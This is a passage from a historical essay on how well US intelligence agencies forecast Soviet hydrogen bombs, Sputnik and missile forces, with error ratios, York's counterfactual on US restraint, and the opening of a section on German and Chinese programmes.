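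Taken literally, the agencies' estimate was right in either case. Its "very unlikely" applied only to a device based on Fuchs's information, and the bomb of August 1953 was a Soviet invention. For independent Soviet approaches, the estimate called a test by mid-1954 a "possibility" but gave no odds. Soviet physicists had also worked for years on a version of the early US design that Fuchs had described. They gave it up around the beginning of 1954, after showing that it could not work, so the estimate's firmest judgment was about a design that would have failed.

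American scientists soon disputed whether the August bomb was a true hydrogen bomb. By September 1953 a panel of four physicists led by Hans Bethe had analysed radioactive debris from the test and found "a substantial thermonuclear reaction", but the weapon did not use the US two-stage design. Bethe later called it "a big boosted fission weapon". The United States had already tested a 500-kiloton bomb that used no fusion. NIE-65 had said that Soviet weapons of 200–500 kilotons were probably feasible, so the size of the August explosion was within what the agencies had expected.

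Wellerstein and Geist think American writers have been too dismissive of the Soviet bomb. An aircraft could carry it, whereas the American Mike device weighed about 80 tons and was useless as a weapon. Both devices drew about the same share of their energy from fusion. Wellerstein and Geist add that the argument over the Soviet bomb was political from the start, because an early Soviet hydrogen bomb would have supported those who said the US programme had started too late.

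The lag also depends on which types of bomb are compared. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's History Staff, which wrote that the Soviet bomb came "a scant nine months after" the American one. This figure compares a Soviet bomb of the limited type with a US two-stage device. Comparing bombs of the same type gives several other figures.

| Capability | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
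|---|---|---|---|
| A test involving fusion | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months |
| A bomb of at least 400 kilotons | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| A two-stage device | November 1952 | November 1955 | 36 months |
| A two-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | March 1954 | November 1955 | 21 months |

Nine months is the right lag for explosive power but not for hydrogen bomb technology. The agencies wrote NIE-65 seven months after Mike, so by a "full scale thermonuclear device" they probably meant something like Mike. If so, their date was sound. The more serious problem was that they had seen no sign of a Soviet programme that was more than three years old and two months from a test.

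### The revised estimate of February 1954

The agencies published their revised view on 16 February 1954 in the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (NIE 11-3A-54). They now judged that the Soviets could make weapons with yields from a few thousand to about a million tons of TNT. They agreed with Bethe's panel that fusion had only boosted the fission yield. They also credited Soviet scientists with competent independent research, whereas eight months earlier they had tied their main forecast to a spy.

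Analysts had dropped the belief that the Soviets were short of uranium, which had done much to mislead them before the first Soviet atomic test. The agencies estimated that East German ore alone had given the Soviets 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium metal by the end of 1953, several times the total supply the CIA had credited them with in 1947.

The agencies now overestimated the power and number of Soviet weapons. To illustrate what the Soviets could do with their material, they described a stockpile with 12 one-megaton bombs at the end of 1953 and 80 by mid-1957. No Soviet test reached a megaton until November 1955. Wellerstein and Geist note that a production version of the August bomb would probably have been stronger than the one tested, so the agencies' figure was not absurd. But by mid-1954 Soviet designers were struggling to get such a bomb above 0.5–1 megaton at a reasonable cost.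 They built a few larger ones but dismantled them untested.

NIE-65 had put the Soviet stockpile in mid-1955 at 300 atomic weapons, with a range of 200 to 600. The February estimate raised this to 390, assuming all were simple 40-kiloton weapons. Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog gives the actual Soviet total for 1955 as about 200, against 3,057 for the United States. The agencies had been surprised by a first demonstration and then overestimated how fast deployment would follow, much as Air Force intelligence had in 1949.

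In the summary of the February estimate, the agencies gave no date for a Soviet two-stage bomb and warned only that new principles of weapon design might make their later figures wrong. Better spying could hardly have given them a date, because Soviet physicists, according to Goncharov, found the two-stage principle in March and April 1954, a month or two after the estimate appeared. They tested a two-stage bomb about twenty months later.

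### Where the Soviet two-stage design came from

In May 1952, Bethe wrote in a secret history that the US design had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Hirsch and Mathews (1990, *The H-Bomb*) obtained part of this history. The Soviets reached the two-stage idea three years after the American physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did, and people looked for a leak.

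Fuchs was the obvious suspect for passing hydrogen bomb secrets to the Soviets, because he had known about the US research up to 1946. Bethe and Teller disagreed about how useful that knowledge was. Bethe argued that calculations in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 programme to be wrong, so Fuchs could only have misled the Soviets. Teller thought the successful design was a fairly slight modification of ideas known in 1946.

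The Soviet records support each of them in part. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls hearing Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, describe collecting documents from Fuchs in London in March 1948. The documents included an early form of one of the ideas behind the two-stage bomb. But Goncharov found that Soviet physicists had treated that part of Fuchs's proposal as a backup and had not analysed it. He believed they returned to it in 1954. If so, it helped them only six years after Fuchs supplied it.

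Hirsch and Mathews suspect that the Soviets got the key idea from Mike's radioactive debris. Bethe told them that this debris could have shown a competent group the "key to the whole business". He also said that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they had found the idea in debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had shared with them. He agreed that the Soviets would have needed about three years to analyse the Mike debris and build a bomb.

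Hirsch and Mathews admit that they don't know whether the Soviets used the debris, and documents made public later make it less likely that they did. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists that the Americans had apparently tested something of the type they were already building, and ordered them to finish theirs. In January 1954, more than a year later, the physicists Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich proposed a two-stage bomb in a memo but still missed the essential step. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog mentions a later Soviet claim to have bungled the fallout analysis. This would be consistent with both Beria's order and the memo, although a government has reasons to deny copying a rival.

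Thomas Reed, a former US weapons designer, proposed that a second spy passed on the secret. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports that historians found the case he made with Danny Stillman sketchy but worth investigating. No document supports the claim. Wellerstein and Geist point out that even after developing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. They also think that security services that had stolen the design would have said so to discredit Sakharov after he became a dissident.

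In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik argues that Sakharov found the answer himself. In his account, Zel'dovich then recognised it from Fuchs's report, which Zel'dovich had read in 1948 but Sakharov had never seen. This would explain why Sakharov plainly claimed credit for his earlier invention but wrote vaguely that several people had reached this one at the same time. Gorelik concedes that his evidence is circumstantial, but his account and Goncharov's both fit the documents better than explanations based on a second spy or the fallout. In both accounts, Soviet scientists did most of the work.

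Soviet physicists may have learned from the Americans that a much better bomb was possible. Goncharov writes that they were convinced of this by news of a huge US test in March 1954, code-named Bravo. They had just abandoned one design and knew that their 1953 type could not have produced such an explosion, which left only a two-stage bomb. Gorelik replies that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project had grasped how large Bravo was. But the Soviet breakthrough came within weeks of the test, which fits Goncharov's account.

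### If the United States had held back

In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he urged the president to give the bomb the highest priority and said the chance that it was feasible was better than even. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he did so because he could not be sure that Stalin would hold back if the United States did.

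In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. His reconstruction is one of the few worked cases of a leader holding back, which is what a pause in AI would involve. In his scenarios, the Soviets continue their programme even though the Americans hold back, and test their first thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, as they really did. The Americans have kept improving their fission bombs, so they already have one at least as powerful as the Soviet bomb. They detect the Soviet test, recognise that it involved fusion and start a crash thermonuclear programme.

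York estimated the date of the US two-stage test by applying the real timetable. The Americans had needed a little under three years to get from Truman's order to the Mike test, and the same interval starting in August 1953 would have ended in about April 1956. He thought they might have done it by September 1955, because they would have had better computers and more experimental data than in 1950. He gave two dates for the Soviet two-stage test. In his "worst plausible" case, it came in November 1955, as it did in reality. In his "most probable" case, it came in 1957 or 1958, because the Soviets would have had no Mike test to spur them on and no fallout from it to study.

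| Scenario | US two-stage test | Soviet two-stage test | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | about 9 months to 3 years |
| York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

Holding back delays the US test by 34 to 41 months in both cases, about as long as the real US lead. The lead disappears if the Soviets keep to their own timetable, and it survives in the most probable case only because they slow down as well. York's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much US progress drove the Soviet programme.

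The Soviet archives, which York did not have, mostly support him on this. Goncharov writes that Soviet leaders put off a decision on the hydrogen bomb until Truman announced his. A Soviet committee discussed it within four days, and the formal order came in under a month. After Mike, Beria demanded more effort, and after Bravo the physicists found the two-stage design. Without these prompts, the Soviets might not have tested even their first thermonuclear bomb by August 1953, so York may have been too pessimistic in assuming they still would have.

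Other evidence counts against a long Soviet delay. Sakharov's team had been working on its own design since 1948, and the Soviet atomic test of August 1949 had freed other scientists to join the work, so an order might well have come in 1950 anyway. The Soviet search for a two-stage design began in 1952, before the Mike test. And if the Soviets learned nothing from the fallout, one of York's two reasons for a delay no longer holds. A delay of some months is easier to defend than his two or three years.

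York's dates for the United States are also uncertain. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea at all without the crash programme. Bethe thought that in the normal course of research, nearly every scientist would have given up. If the discovery was partly luck, a second attempt could have taken much longer than the first. But the Soviets also made the discovery, probably without being told the answer, which suggests that it took less luck than Bethe thought.

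York's scenarios also depend on a warning from the Soviets. The Americans restart their programme because they see the August 1953 test of a less advanced bomb, which came more than two years before the Soviets tested a two-stage one. Intelligence estimates would not have given that warning, since NIE-65 had found no evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme two months before the test. If the Soviets had gone straight to a two-stage bomb, the United States would have restarted its own programme only after falling behind.

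Even then, York thought, the danger would have been small, because a country needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons. In 1955 the United States had about fifteen times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and bases much closer to its rival's territory. It was so far ahead in deployment that it could have lost some or all of its lead in first demonstrations with little danger.

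The possible gain was an arms agreement that would have prevented or at least delayed the hydrogen bomb. York put the chance of this at much less than even but thought it worth the risk. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building the bomb.

Vannevar Bush, who had run US military research during the war, saw another opportunity in 1952. He urged the secretary of state to postpone Mike and seek an agreement with the Soviets to stop testing. He argued that the two sides could monitor compliance themselves, because each could detect the other's explosions. By then the United States had its two-stage design and was close to demonstrating it, so it would have had less work to catch up on if the Soviets had broken the agreement.

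## Forecasts of Soviet rockets: the first satellite and the missile force

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957, close to the date that US intelligence agencies had forecast. The agencies' forecasts of the Soviet missile force were much less accurate. In late 1957 they forecast up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when the Soviets had four. US officials then forecast too few for most of the 1960s. Nearly all the forecasts of the atomic bomb, by contrast, erred in the same direction, predicting slower progress than occurred.

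A rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead between continents, called an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), can also put a small satellite into orbit. The Soviets launched Sputnik on the type of rocket they had first flown successfully as an ICBM on 21 August 1957. US analysts therefore used much of the same evidence to follow both programmes.

### Dating the first satellite

In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an aide to the CIA's director, wrote that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible". He thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to do it. In the summer of 1955 both governments announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958.

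That December, NIE 11-12-55 estimated that the Soviets could have a simple satellite by 1958. A month later, the CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence thought they could launch one in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no cost or effort. In October 1956, the office still expected them to be able to launch one in early 1957. NIE 11-5-57, of March 1957, said that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

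In the table's error ratios, "by 1958" means 1 January 1958, "late 1956 or early 1957" means 1 January 1957, "early 1957" means 31 March 1957 and "in 1957" means 31 December 1957.

| Date of estimate | Source | When a launch would be possible | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1954 | Bissell | within three years | 1.0 |
| December 1955 | NIE 11-12-55 | by 1958 | 0.9 |
| January 1956 | CIA scientific office | late 1956 or early 1957, with an all-out effort | 1.8 |
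| October 1956 | CIA scientific office | early 1957 | 2.1 |
| March 1957 | NIE 11-5-57 | in 1957 | 0.7 |

The October 1957 launch is consistent with both NIE forecasts, "by 1958" and "in 1957". Their ratios are below 1 only because the Soviets launched before the deadline. The scientific office's forecast was too early, since the Soviets could hardly have launched a satellite in early 1957 when their rocket did not fly successfully until August.

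The agencies got the year right with very little information. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (NIE 11-5-57) described missiles as a field in which "positive intelligence is minimal". A later post-mortem found that the estimate had relied more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Herbert Scoville, who ran the scientific office, told CIA trainees much the same in 1961.

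But the analysts had one advantage over their colleagues who had tried to date the atomic bomb, because the Soviets had announced what they were going to do and roughly when. Someone who believed the 1955 announcement and picked the middle of the Geophysical Year would have predicted a launch at the end of March 1958. That forecast would have been six months too late, with an error ratio of about 0.8, and forecasts based on secret intelligence were only slightly better.

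Soviet statements could also mislead. In April 1956 the CIA heard that Leonid Sedov, whom it regarded as the programme's lead scientist, had said that the satellites might not be ready in time. Analysts could not tell whether the Soviets were having trouble or wanted the Americans to relax. On 30 September 1957 the CIA circulated a report from a scientific conference in Washington which suggested that the satellite was still being tested, but the Soviets launched it on the last day of the conference.

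All five estimates concerned what the Soviets could do. In an internal CIA review of May 1958, *A Study of National Intelligence Estimates on the USSR 1950-1957*, the estimator Abbot Smith wrote that the agencies were proud of having said that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957, but had never predicted that the Soviets would do so.

### Why the public was surprised

Sputnik stunned the American public and press but not US officials, according to the CIA's introduction to a collection of its documents on the launch. The public was surprised mainly because the estimates were secret. The CIA had told a few senior members of Congress what to expect, but most members knew nothing. The CIA gave two congressional committees eight briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but the satellite estimate does not appear in the records of those briefings. After the launch, President Eisenhower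 chose not to reveal what he had known.

Officials had also paid less attention to prestige than the public did. In 1955 the administration chose the Navy's Vanguard over an Army proposal that used an existing military rocket, even though Vanguard still needed two new rocket stages and would take about a year longer. It did so partly because Vanguard would carry better scientific instruments and partly to keep the satellite separate from the military missile programme. CIA officials had warned that the first country to launch a satellite would win a propaganda victory, but Eisenhower did not think of the launch as a race.

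Much of this history comes from CIA authors writing in the agency's journal, who treat Sputnik as a case of successful warning. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion because newspapers and congressmen had accused it of failing. The dated estimates support that conclusion for the year of the launch, but the evidence for the final months is weaker. In its introduction, the CIA states that the scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent. Yet on 5 July the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, wrote to the Defense Department that information on the timing was "very sketchy" and that his analysts could not yet give a probability for any date.

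Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. She said the colonel in charge of the relevant committee refused to circulate this because he did not believe anything the Soviets said. The CIA authors found no report of the date from before July, when a Soviet scientist was quoted as saying "this September or October". If her account is right, the agency had good information on the date and did not pass it on.

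The Soviet Union orbited the first satellite, and the United States caught up about four months later, on 31 January 1958. The satellite estimates can therefore show whether analysts could predict when a rival would first demonstrate a technology, but not whether they understood how much a follower gains from going second.

The American delay also came from a decision about priorities. Eisenhower said after Sputnik that the United States could already have put a satellite in orbit if it had combined the project with its military programmes. In 1946 RAND, a research organisation, had projected that the country could launch one in 1951. A Soviet analyst who relied on that projection would have expected an American satellite about seven years too soon, though it is not clear that RAND misjudged the engineering.

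### The missile gap

Before Sputnik, the agencies forecast the date of the first Soviet ICBM force fairly well. In three estimates between October 1954 and March 1957, they put it in 1960–61. They knew their evidence was weak. The CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (March 1957) described firm evidence as "still extremely meager". Garthoff dates the first operational force to 1961, though the Soviets then had fewer than the ten launchers that US estimators required for an operational force. If mid-1961 counts as the arrival date, the three forecasts have error ratios of about 1.1.

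The agencies gave up this date within months of the first Soviet tests. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter writes in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that US officials had learned in secret earlier in 1957, before Sputnik, that the first Soviet ICBM test had come sooner than they expected. Sputnik then made the error public. In November 1957 the agencies tentatively judged, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1957), that the Soviets could have about ten prototype ICBMs ready for use in 1959 or earlier. By December they had moved the date to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The error ratio for that forecast is about 3.4.

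Smith finished his review soon after this revision. He listed the 1960–61 date among the agencies' important mistakes because they had since replaced it with an earlier one, but the old date was much more accurate. He had warned in the same review that he could often compare an estimate only with a later estimate, since the facts about the Soviet Union were still unknown, and that this tested consistency rather than accuracy.

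The agencies had learned that a Soviet rocket could fly a long distance. This was evidence about a first demonstration, but they also treated it as evidence about deployment. In their special estimate of December 1957 (CIA 1957), they wrote that the Soviets could probably have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. Garthoff takes this to mean 100 by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The estimators admitted that 500, their threshold for a "substantial" capability, was as arbitrary as the ten.

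The agencies had not seen any such force. They reasoned from what Soviet factories could produce and what crews could learn to operate, and they assumed that the programme had extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. In another estimate, which the State Department later published, they started from what the Soviets would need and calculated that 400–500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging US bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Both estimates could be useful to planners, but neither was a forecast of what the Soviets would choose to build.

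Doubts grew over time. In an early 1960 estimate, which the State Department also published, the agencies judged that the Soviets were testing their ICBM in an "orderly" way rather than in a crash programme. In a 1960 estimate they called their projections "highly tentative" and gave none beyond 1963.

The agencies also disagreed about what the evidence meant. The Soviets tested hardly any ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought they had stopped because the missile worked and they were busy deploying it. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile still had unsolved problems. Both explanations fitted the pause, so each side could keep its forecast.

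The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) compare the agencies' positions from the year before. The table's last row gives the actual number of launchers, from Garthoff.

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Actual | 4 | no more than about 209 |

The Army and Navy forecasts were far too high for 1961 but close for 1963. The CIA's estimate in the briefing notes of 8 May 1961 was still too high, but the agency had cut its figure for mid-1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100 after reviewing its evidence.

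Photographs from US satellites settled the argument that summer. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that in September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to 10–25 launchers. Even that was too many, since the Soviets had deployed only four of their bulky first-generation missile, the SS-6, and had decided to wait for a better one. In June, the agencies had still been forecasting up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number for that date at 205–235.

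We can turn these forecasts of numbers into forecasts of time by finding when the Soviets reached the predicted total. Wohlstetter's figures imply that they passed 500 launchers between October 1966 and mid-1967, whereas the December 1957 estimate had forecast up to that many by mid-1961, an error ratio of 2.5 to 2.7. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast up to 1,450 by mid-1966, and Garthoff writes that the Soviets reached that number in 1971, a ratio of about 2. Both forecasts were upper figures, so the ratios somewhat overstate the error in the forecasters' central expectations. Still, these forecasts had the Soviets moving too fast, whereas those about the first atomic bomb had them moving too slowly.

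#### The missiles aimed at Europe

The agencies overestimated some kinds of Soviet missile, but at first they underestimated how many launchers the Soviets would deploy for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers. The forecast rose to 275–300 in June 1961, 350–450 that September and 550–650 in July 1962. By March 1963, with about 600 launchers complete and 75 more under construction, the agencies expected a total of 700–750. The Soviets stopped at 709.

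Wohlstetter calculates that US forecasts for 1963 underestimated the number of Soviet medium-range missiles by about as much as they overestimated the number of ICBMs. Analysts had therefore misjudged which missiles the Soviets wanted, but had not badly overestimated how many they could build. Garthoff blames "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that a rival sees its situation as one's own country would. American analysts thought of Europe as a secondary theatre, but the Soviets had US nuclear forces stationed close to their borders.

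The same thing had happened with bombers. Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 700–800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States, but the Soviets never had more than 150, not counting 50 used as tankers. The agencies forecast about 700 jet medium bombers by 1958, and the Soviets had more than twice that many by 1960. Whether US forecasts of Soviet air power in those years were too fast or too slow depends on which aircraft one counts.

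### The forecasts of the 1960s

By 1964 the Soviets had about 200 ICBMs. Many Americans thought this was all the Soviets wanted, because 200 missiles would be enough to destroy the largest American cities. In April 1965 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, said in an interview that there was no indication that the Soviets were trying to build a nuclear force as large as the American one. By mid-1967 the Soviets had 570 ICBMs. In early 1968 McNamara's department reported that the number had risen from 340 to 720 in a year, and predicted that the growth would slow. The Soviets later passed the US total.

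Wohlstetter measured how far off such forecasts had been. He was arguing against a popular theory that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet forces, built too many weapons in response and so drove the Soviets to build more. From the secretary of defense's annual statements for 1962 to 1972, he extracted all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that he could check by mid-1972. He preferred these statements to the NIEs because they contained precise numbers, officials used them to justify US programmes, and the secretary had said that his high figures were above the highest in the NIEs.

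Each forecast gave a range for the number of weapons the Soviets would have. The actual number never fell below the range. It exceeded the middle of the range in 49 of the 51 cases and the top in 42 (Wohlstetter 1974, part 2).

Wohlstetter also divided the forecast number by the actual number. His ratio compares quantities, not times, but a figure below 1 again means the forecast was too slow.

| Weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range ÷ actual total | Top of range ÷ actual total | Middle of range ÷ actual increase |
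|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | not given |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0.77 | 0.87 | not given |

The last column is the most informative. By the late 1960s US officials could see most of the launchers the Soviets would have a few years later, because the Soviets had already built or started them. Suppose a rival has 900 launchers finished or under construction, an official forecasts 1,000, and the rival ends up with 1,200. The official has forecast 83% of the total but only 100 of the 300 new launchers. Wohlstetter adjusted roughly for launchers already built or started, allowing seven months for information to reach the forecasters. On average, the Soviets added three times as many ICBMs and about twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the middle of the forecast range.

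If the Soviets built ICBMs at a steady rate, they added the forecast number in about a third of the forecast time. That is equivalent to an error ratio of about 0.33, in the same range as the CIA's forecasts of the atomic bomb.

#### How much the comparison proves

Wohlstetter refuted the claim that US officials always overestimated, using ten years of forecasts that were nearly all too low. Those forecasts are not enough to show that officials usually underestimate, and he did not claim that they do. He thought officials sometimes overestimated, sometimes underestimated and sometimes got it right.

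His results depend heavily on the years he chose. His first forecast dates from February 1962, a few months after satellite photographs had ended the missile gap. If he had started in December 1957, his list would have included some of the largest overestimates of the Cold War. He discussed the missile gap separately and thought it helped cause the later underestimates, since officials who had been publicly embarrassed by overestimating were likely to err in the other direction.

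The 51 forecasts are also not all independent. The secretary's staff revised the same predictions each year, so one mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have produced all 11 of the low ICBM forecasts. Another 25 forecasts were about bombers, which officials expected the Soviets to retire faster than they did. Keeping old aircraft in service isn't catching up, so the 26 missile forecasts are better evidence. They also had larger errors.

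Les Aspin, a congressman who later became secretary of defense, reviewed US forecasts of Soviet weapons in 1980 and concluded that forecasters had underestimated some and overestimated others. This is compatible with Wohlstetter's figures, because Aspin covered a wider set of forecasts. His conclusion describes the whole period better, given the missile gap and the errors about bombers.

The intelligence agencies, like the secretary of defense, forecast badly. According to the CIA's history *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the NIEs of the 1960s failed to foresee how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the number of US missiles. The Wilson Center notes that officials began to see the NIEs on Soviet nuclear forces as a problem in the mid-1960s, partly because the Soviet force was growing unexpectedly, and that the estimates of 1966 and 1967 differed significantly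 in their forecasts of ICBMs.

The underestimates later became an argument for distrusting the agencies altogether. In 1976 the government asked a group of outside experts, known as Team B, to judge whether the evidence behind the NIEs supported a more alarming view of Soviet aims. The group's report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), reviewed the agencies' record as far back as the early 1960s. But it concentrated on Soviet aims and did not assess the chances of achieving them, so even a correct account of those aims would not have shown when the Soviets would achieve superiority.

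### Why the error changed direction

Better information explains part of the change. In the late 1950s the agencies could not see whether the Soviets were deploying ICBMs, so they relied on an assumption about Soviet effort until satellites made that unnecessary. By the later 1960s, US estimates of the launchers already under construction were on average 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. The Soviets took about a year and a half to finish an ICBM launcher and two and a half years to finish a submarine-based one, so analysts could forecast accurately about that far ahead.

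For longer-term forecasts, analysts had to predict decisions that Soviet leaders might not have made yet, and photographs could not reveal those decisions. Wohlstetter found no sign that these forecasts improved as information accumulated. Analysts had stopped assuming that the Soviets would build as many missiles as they could and started assuming that they would stop when they had enough, but the new assumption was just as wrong.

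The interests of the armed services explain less. The Air Force gave the highest forecasts during the missile gap, and it operated the US bombers and land-based missiles that a large Soviet force would have helped to justify. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest forecasts. But the State Department's intelligence bureau bought no missiles, and its forecasts were nearly as high as the Air Force's. Service interests also don't explain the 1960s, when a secretary of defense published forecasts that were too low even though he was asking Congress for money.

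Caution about the Soviet threat had a larger effect in the 1950s. Garthoff writes that the agencies never directly asked whether US policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Policymakers should have decided that, but intelligence officers sometimes decided it for them because they believed an overestimate was the less harmful mistake. Smith saw the effect in the papers on Soviet capabilities to attack the United States, which described attacks "almost certainly outside the bounds of probability, yet within the bounds of possibility". He thought specialists could use such papers properly, but an ordinary reader would find them terrifying.

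This caution alone would have kept the forecasts of the 1960s too high as well. The secretary of defense was still trying to be cautious, since he set the top of his range above the agencies' highest figure, but the Soviets exceeded it in 42 of 51 cases. A safety margin helps only if it is added to a sensible central forecast. When the central forecast for new missiles is a third of the true number, a moderate margin will not cover the difference.

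The missile gap had also shown that an overestimate could do more harm than analysts had believed. McNamara came to think that the United States had built more missiles than it needed because it had prepared for a Soviet force that did not appear. Officials who have drawn that lesson have a reason to discount the next warning, and Wohlstetter describes outside advisers in 1969–72 who treated every pause in Soviet construction as a sign that the build-up was ending. Some of those pauses may have been due only to the Russian winter, or to Soviet preparations for a new type of missile.

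Garthoff adds an explanation that makes both sets of forecasts harder to score. The analysts treated Soviet plans as fixed facts to be discovered, and rarely considered that the Soviets might be reacting to the United States. If the exaggerated forecasts of the 1950s led the United States to build a large missile force, and the Soviets then decided to match it, the early overestimates would have helped cause the build-up that later forecasters missed.

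Wohlstetter rejected any automatic version of this argument, because a government that expects a huge rival force may decide that competing is hopeless. The CIA's history does describe the Soviets as willing to match or exceed US missile numbers, which could reflect a reaction to the US build-up or a long-standing wish for equality. Either way, analysts could not have forecast the size of the Soviet force from Soviet industry and technology alone, because it also depended on how many missiles Soviet leaders thought they needed to match the Americans.

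## Forecasts about other rivals: Germany, China, Japan and North Korea

Like forecasts about the Soviet Union, forecasts about other rivals erred in both directions. Allied scientists feared a German atomic bomb and Western computer scientists feared a Japanese lead in AI, but neither happened. China and North Korea did catch up, in each case soon after US intelligence agencies had told policymakers that there was probably more time. It is too early to judge most of the forecasts about Chinese chipmaking. People remember these five cases largely because something went wrong, so the cases can show how forecasts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

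Nearly all the forecasts about China's weapons and North Korea's missiles were official. Individual scientists and writers made the forecasts about Germany and Japan, and both governments and companies have made forecasts about Chinese chips.

### Germany's wartime atomic project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army started a uranium project the next year, well before the United States made a serious effort. Allied scientists knew how good German physicists were and assumed they were working hard on a bomb. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the heads of US war research, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. In August 1943 the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller warned Robert Oppenheimer that Germany might have enough material for many bombs by the end of the year.

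Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built even a working reactor. Bethe and Teller had allowed a little over four months, and nearly 21 months had passed since their warning, so the error ratio is at least 4.7. This ratio overstates their error because they were warning of a danger, not predicting the likeliest date.

The scientists had good reason to respect German physics but could only guess how hard the German government was trying. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the project small. The US project went on to employ more than 100,000 people. US intelligence became confident that the German project was much smaller only in late 1944, when a team following the Allied armies found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

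Stalin's government made the all-out effort to build a bomb that Germany's had not, so Bethe's 1946 forecast underestimated the Soviet Union. Fear of a German bomb had been a main reason for the speed of the US project. A leader that overestimates a rival, as the US did Germany, is unlikely to slow down, even when it could do so safely.

### China's first atomic bomb

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. US agencies had been trying for years to predict the date, and the CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) estimated that China could test a plutonium bomb in early 1963. The estimate assumed that China had finished a uranium metal plant by the end of 1960 and that the plant produced 30 tons a month, a rate based on early Soviet experience. China would then have had the 200 tons needed to fill a reactor by September 1961. The reactor would have reached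 full power in early 1962 and made enough plutonium for one bomb about a year later.

The agencies had not found a reactor and did not expect China to keep to this timetable. They thought the test would probably come later than 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years". The Soviet Union had withdrawn its technicians in mid-1960, and the Chinese economy was in crisis. The agencies counted only about 40,000 researchers and technicians in China, compared with 300,000 in Japan and 750,000 in the Soviet Union.

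The analysts also considered whether China might use uranium-235 instead. Aerial photographs from 1959 showed a 2,000-foot-long building at Lanzhou that looked like part of a gaseous diffusion plant for separating it. But they could see no power supply and thought the plant needed a second building, so they concluded that the plant probably could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1965.

In a draft estimate of December 1962, the agencies again thought a Chinese nuclear test was possible in 1963 but more likely some years later. The Air Force dissented and correctly predicted a test in 1963 or 1964 (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). The agencies never approved the draft because they wanted to wait for more evidence.

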